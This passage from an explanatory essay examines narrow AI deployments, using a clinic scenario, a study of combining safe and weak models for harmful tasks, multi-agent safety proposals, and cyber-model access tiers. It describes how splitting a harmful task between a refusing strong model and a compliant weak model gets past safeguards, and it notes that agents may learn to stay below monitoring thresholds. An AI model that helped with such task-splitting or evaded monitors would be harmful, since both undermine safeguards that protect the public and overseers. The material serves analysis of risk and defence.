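A system can also do something forbidden without having a goal. Suppose the clinic uses one assistant to summarise letters, another to keep the list of patients in treatment, and a third to book appointments. Only a receptionist may cancel a chemotherapy session, but the booking assistant may release slots held for patients who are no longer in treatment. The first assistant summarises a letter about a patient who has finished her first course of chemotherapy, and shortens this to "finished chemotherapy". The second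 assistant then takes her off the list, and the booking assistant gives her next session to somebody else. The only mistake was in the summary, and all three assistants stayed within their permissions, but together they cancelled a chemotherapy session without anyone's approval.

### Safe models in harmful combinations

People can also deliberately combine systems to do harm. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, an early systematic study. They paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complies but lacks skill. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy but harmful work. The strong model did the harmless work, and the weak model did the harmful work.

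| Harmful task | Models (weak, strong) | Weak alone | Strong alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Explicit images of unrealistic scenes | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Scripts for hacking | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 2% | 22% |

The strong model helped without being tricked into breaking its rules. Dividing the work was not enough by itself. On the coding task, Llama succeeded 3% of the time when it did both parts (the figure in the table), and Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone.

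The table shows pairs that worked well, but other pairs worked less well. Llama 2 13B reached only 4% on the coding task with Claude 3 Opus, and Mixtral rose only from 25% to 31%. The exact rates are uncertain because Claude wrote the coding and hacking tasks and GPT-4 graded the results. But Jones and colleagues reasonably argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

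The models tested are now old. Success tended to rise when either model was more capable, which suggests that newer pairs could do more. But a weak model that improves enough can do the task alone. Mistral 7B, for example, already succeeded at the coding task 24% of the time by itself. Adding a strong model probably makes the most difference on tasks just beyond what compliant models can do alone.

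These results mean that a scope restriction can work perfectly and still leave a product useful for harm. A coding assistant that refused everything except ordinary programming could have supplied the innocent part. Jones and colleagues add that even a model limited to explaining information, for example by summarising server logs, could prepare difficult material for a weaker model. A booking assistant that stayed on task, however, could contribute almost nothing.

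### What one provider can see

Harmless answers can also add up to a harmful disclosure. Suppose the clinic uses separate assistants from three companies for parking, bookings and general information, and a man wants to know why one of his employees is visiting.

- The parking assistant confirms that her car has a space for seven on Thursday evening.
- The booking assistant shows that, of the two doctors working then, only one is still free.
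- The information assistant explains that the other doctor's Thursday evenings are for fertility treatment.

The parking assistant has no health records, the booking assistant doesn't name patients, and the information assistant repeats what is on the clinic's website. Each answer is within that assistant's scope, but the employer has learned something none of the assistants was allowed to tell him.

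Each company can detect misuse that shows up in its own traffic, such as one account asking about hundreds of cars. It can't see what the employer already knows or what he will do with the answer. A filter can detect a harmful purpose only if it makes some messages more likely than an innocent purpose would:

odds of harm after the message = odds before × *P*(message | harmful purpose) / *P*(message | innocent purpose)

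If the employer asks about Thursday evenings in the same words and as often as any patient would, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Even a perfect filter for off-topic messages would let his question through, because it is on topic.

If the clinic can compare all three logs, it might notice one person asking about the same evening in three places. But it has to recognise that person across three products, which is hard if he doesn't log in. A combined log would also hold in one place the information the clinic had kept separate, making it a more attractive target for theft. It may be simpler to design each assistant on the assumption that a stranger will combine its answers with those of the other assistants. If the parking assistant had confirmed a space only to the person who reserved it, the employer could not have gone beyond his first question.

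In the kind of misuse Jones and colleagues studied, nobody may be able to compare the models' logs. The weak models were open, so a person could run them on a private computer. The strong model's developer would see only innocent requests. It might notice a suspicious pattern across several of them, but it wouldn't see the step that made the result harmful.

### Safety for networks of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents with complementary skills. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none could produce alone. The first coordinates the work, the second searches for company filings, the third extracts the figures and the fourth writes code to analyse them.

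"Distributional AGI Safety" expects cheap, specialised agents to multiply because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks. Shared protocols let these agents find and call one another. The network's general ability might then grow slowly, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. It might not need a coordinator, since agents could buy skills from each other. The network could include people, hired for narrow jobs that the agents can't do.

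If narrow systems did add up to a general one, it might be hard to notice, because there would be no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that regularly solve tasks in a wide range of fields that no member can solve alone. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up their hypothesis, describes a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is safe.

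The idea that a network will get there first looks weaker than it did in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models couldn't complete software tasks longer than about three hours, whereas single agents can now handle much longer ones. But capable agents will interact whichever comes first, so the safety problem remains. The researchers propose four layers of defence:

- **Market design.** Agents would trade services in an environment with monitored connections to the outside world. Each would register a role, such as data analyst, and get only the permissions for that role. An agent that runs code could reach one that holds data only through a monitored gateway. Agents doing high-stakes work would put down a deposit and lose it if they caused harm through malice or negligence.
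- **Baseline safety.** Every agent would have to meet standards for alignment, resistance to attack and reliable shutdown before it could take part.
- **Monitoring.** Automated systems and independent human overseers would watch for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do, and testers would attack whole groups as well as single agents.
- **Regulation.** The law could hold a group of agents responsible as one entity, as it does with a company. This would help with the "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

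Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The network is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every connection that allows this could also allow harm. The volume of activity could overwhelm the people who check it, and agents may learn to stay just below the thresholds that trigger alarms. Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could win customers unless buyers pay extra for certified ones. Many of the proposed measures are not yet fully developed. Even if they were, a market of registered agents would not control a weak model that somebody runs at home.

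The clinic can apply some of these ideas on a small scale, because it decides how its own assistants are connected. It could require the booking assistant to check the hospital's treatment record before releasing a slot, instead of relying on another assistant's list. It could also have the calendar software block any change to a chemotherapy session until a receptionist approves it, whichever assistant asks and whatever reason it gives.

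## Who keeps a deployment narrow over time?

How long a restriction lasts depends on who can loosen it and what they would gain. A clinic can have its calendar software block every change to a chemotherapy session, then remove the block a month later because the receptionists are tired of approving changes. Claude Mythos is a good test case. Anthropic first offered this general-purpose model in April 2026, to about 50 organisations and for one purpose. By late 2026, individual researchers could apply to use its successors.

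### From fifty organisations to two hundred

On April 7, Anthropic announced a programme in which companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. The model found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic did not plan to release the preview generally, but it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

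The limit on who could use the model seems to have failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who got access on the day of the announcement. According to Bloomberg's source, they had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), said the company was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". If that is how they got in, the weak point was a supplier's systems, not the model's behaviour. Anthropic's partners had agreed to use the preview for defensive security, but nothing in the model enforced that purpose, and it apparently did other work for whoever could reach it.

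Every new organisation is another place where access can leak. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200.

Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from roughly 50 partners to roughly 200 on June 2, adding organisations from more than 15 countries in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) cites as reasons the more than 10,000 serious flaws the first partners had found and the company's estimate that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access.

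### General release, with a block

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse. It said it had not yet built them and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

These two steps conflict less than they seem to. The missing safeguards had to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. With Fable 5, Anthropic gave up much of that precision and blocked dual-use cyber work for everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 sends users who make certain high-risk requests about cybersecurity or biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone whose innocent question triggers the block can therefore still get an answer, which makes it easier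 for Anthropic to err on the side of caution.

Three days after the release, the US government overrode the company's choice of users. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes an order from the Commerce Secretary to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including those employed by Anthropic. A disagreement over a possible way around the model's safeguards was part of the background. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

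If the clinic's assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped booking appointments for almost three weeks, even though nobody was worried about appointments. The clinic controls its own restrictions but cannot decide who may use the underlying model.

In August Anthropic opened another route to Mythos 5 by running it inside the company's code scanner, whose customers can't prompt the model. On October 6 it widened direct access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for vetted security professionals, all of which include Mythos 5.1. The original Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. The other two tiers are Defense Access and Red Team Access, the latter named after the practice of attacking a system to test it. Anthropic's support page invites independent researchers and bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access.

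The price also fell. Partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version from $8. A high price is a crude way to limit how much code a person with a small budget can search for flaws.

In October, four months after Fable 5 came out, the publicly available models still blocked most cyber work. But by then, vetting had replaced the rule limiting access to a small group of large organisations.

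### OpenAI's three levels of access

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the programme's levels as of May.

| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Standard | General work, including programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, checking patches |
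| GPT-5.5-Cyber (limited preview) | Most permissive, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised penetration testing and other staged attacks |

OpenAI illustrates the differences with two requests, where the answer depends on which account sends the request. In the first, a user asks for a working demonstration of how to exploit a published flaw. The default model refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 builds the demonstration and runs it against a test server. In the second, the user wants to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the software to do it. As OpenAI prints the requests, the user doesn't say in either one who owns the website or whether the owner agreed.

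OpenAI keeps some requests off limits even after approval: credential theft, evading detection, maintaining lasting access to someone's system, deploying malware and exploiting third parties' systems. Identifying the last of these requires information from outside the conversation, because the commands for a break-in look much the same as those for a penetration test of a client's server.

OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It says the model is "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and doesn't expect it to do better on every cyber test. Specialists get a model that refuses less, as they do with GPT-Rosalind in biology. Fable and Mythos 5.1 also share one underlying model, so customers who pass Anthropic's vetting can use more of that model's existing capabilities.

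These programmes are narrow in an unusual sense, because the developer specifies a purpose and vets users, then removes some of the restrictions that apply to everyone else. A vetted user of GPT-5.5-Cyber has access to more dangerous abilities than a member of the public using the general model.

A filter can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who sends the same request, but vetting applicants can reduce the share of users who are malicious. If 20 of 1,000 applicants are malicious, and vetting admits 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones, it lets in 882 honest users and one malicious user. The malicious share falls from 2% to about 0.1%. The developer can then answer requests it would have to refuse from strangers, but the remaining attacker also gets the permissive version.

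Vetting also has to cover what happens after approval. Since June 1, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, though organisations may instead confirm that their own login systems do so. According to its help page, OpenAI also expects approved customers to keep a separate workspace for internal security work, and forbids them to resell access or build it into products for their own customers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are worried about those customers, whom nobody has vetted, but Anthropic lets partners build Mythos into their products as long as the products' users can't prompt the model directly.

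The boundaries between the levels are easy to move. In May, OpenAI listed secure code review as a use of GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access. The help page, from about a month later, lists it under the default model and adds exploit development to the uses of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both documents describe intended uses, so the safeguards may not have changed, but a customer who relied on the May description would have had to notice the change.

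RUSI accepts that access tiers can be reasonable but objects to how companies set them. It asks who decides, what published criteria they use, and what applicants can do if they are refused. It also reports that some security researchers don't understand what type of access they have received. Axios raises a related concern about competition: an AI company that chooses which defenders get its strongest model also influences which security firms do well.

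### What the law does with a purpose

A company can rewrite its own access rules at any time, but under the EU AI Act, a product's stated purpose has legal consequences. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials all count as evidence of that purpose. If the clinic's software firm advertises that its assistant "spots urgent cases", that claim helps define the assistant's purpose, even if the system prompt forbids medical judgements.

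Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. An assistant that moves appointments would normally not be high-risk, but the Act's list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients. Under Article 25, a deployer, such as a clinic, becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A clinic that started using its booking assistant to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first would therefore have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and have the system assessed, even though it didn't write the software.

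The software firm would no longer count as that system's provider. It would still have to cooperate with the clinic and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk one. This exception gives the firm a reason to state a narrow purpose in writing, but no equal reason to enforce it in the software.

Article 25 also doesn't cover most changes in how a system is used. If the clinic lets the assistant write its newsletter, the purpose has changed but the system is still not high-risk, so the clinic doesn't take on a provider's duties. The rule about triage has little force yet, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as triage. They also postponed the duties from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such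 as many medical devices.

American rules on medical devices also depend on what software is for, so Weissman and colleagues could test whether a general chatbot performed the functions of a device.

Under the Act, the duties of the company that makes the underlying model depend on what the model can do. A general-purpose model is one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Its provider must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which can pose "systemic risk", must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup>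 operations belongs to this group. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

These duties still apply when a customer builds something narrow. The developer of the clinic's model must still assess what it can do with pathogens, because the same weights serve thousands of other products and someone could steal them. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells a product containing its own model has to meet the duties for both the model and the product. A developer therefore could not avoid the model duties by offering a model only inside a code scanner. The exception is a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

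Fine-tuning a model usually doesn't give the clinic's software firm a model provider's duties. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a firm becomes the provider of a modified model when its changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training on a few thousand booking conversations uses far less.

RUSI contrasts the EU's approach with what the US did in June. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the EU's AI Office published powers to demand information about a general-purpose model and to evaluate it. The American executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models above a classified threshold, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify. As worded, the June 12 order excluded foreign nationals from Fable 5 regardless of purpose, whether they wanted a recipe or an exploit.

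### The pressure to widen

Staged release is older than these programmes. RUSI notes that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to assess the model and discuss its effects. Each stage is temporary by design, so the useful test of a staged release is whether protections improve before the next group gets access.

Much of the pressure to widen access to Mythos comes from its value for defence. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. A water company outside the programme had the same kinds of flaws as one inside it, but fewer ways to find them. Restricting access protects such a company only as long as attackers have nothing comparable.

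That period may be short. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. On that timeline, defenders would have until some time between December 2026 and June 2027. RUSI reports that some open models were catching up with frontier systems in cyber tests, though closed models kept an advantage in the hardest exploitation work. Holding back the newest model also does not restrict older ones. Anthropic says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

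The argument that a developer should release an unrestricted model because competitors soon will is somewhat suspect, since every developer can make it about the others. If each releases early because it expects a rival to, together they cause the early releases they predicted. The prospect of a rival's release is a better reason to help defenders quickly than to give everyone the unrestricted model.

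A head start also helps only if defenders use it to repair software, and Anthropic describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. Suppose a group of organisations finds 1,000 flaws a month and fixes 300. After six months it has a list of 4,200 unfixed flaws. Doubling the number of searchers makes the list grow faster unless they also write and install patches. The flaws would exist whether or not anyone listed them, but the list is worth stealing, and an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws. When it launched a wider defence effort in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The shortage of repair capacity is a reason to widen access first to those who can fix software, such as the maintainers of open-source libraries, and more slowly to those who would mostly search.

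Commercial pressure favours faster release. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. He wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, though CyberScoop's article conflates the two.

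Anthropic's pause is the clearest sign in this history that a developer will stop widening deployment when protections fall behind, even if it has to delay some launches. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose on the news. This suggests investors didn't mind, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what they would accept over a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes other companies will match visible restraint because recruits and customers reward it.

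The pause applies only to new models, not to those already on sale. It is also voluntary, so the company that imposed it can decide that the filters have become good enough. Outsiders can check that decision only if Anthropic publishes the standard and lets someone else test against it. Amodei proposes putting a similar rule into law. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, a company would not be allowed to train it further or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security. A government body could then decide when a pause was warranted, and a company under pressure from customers could not end it alone.
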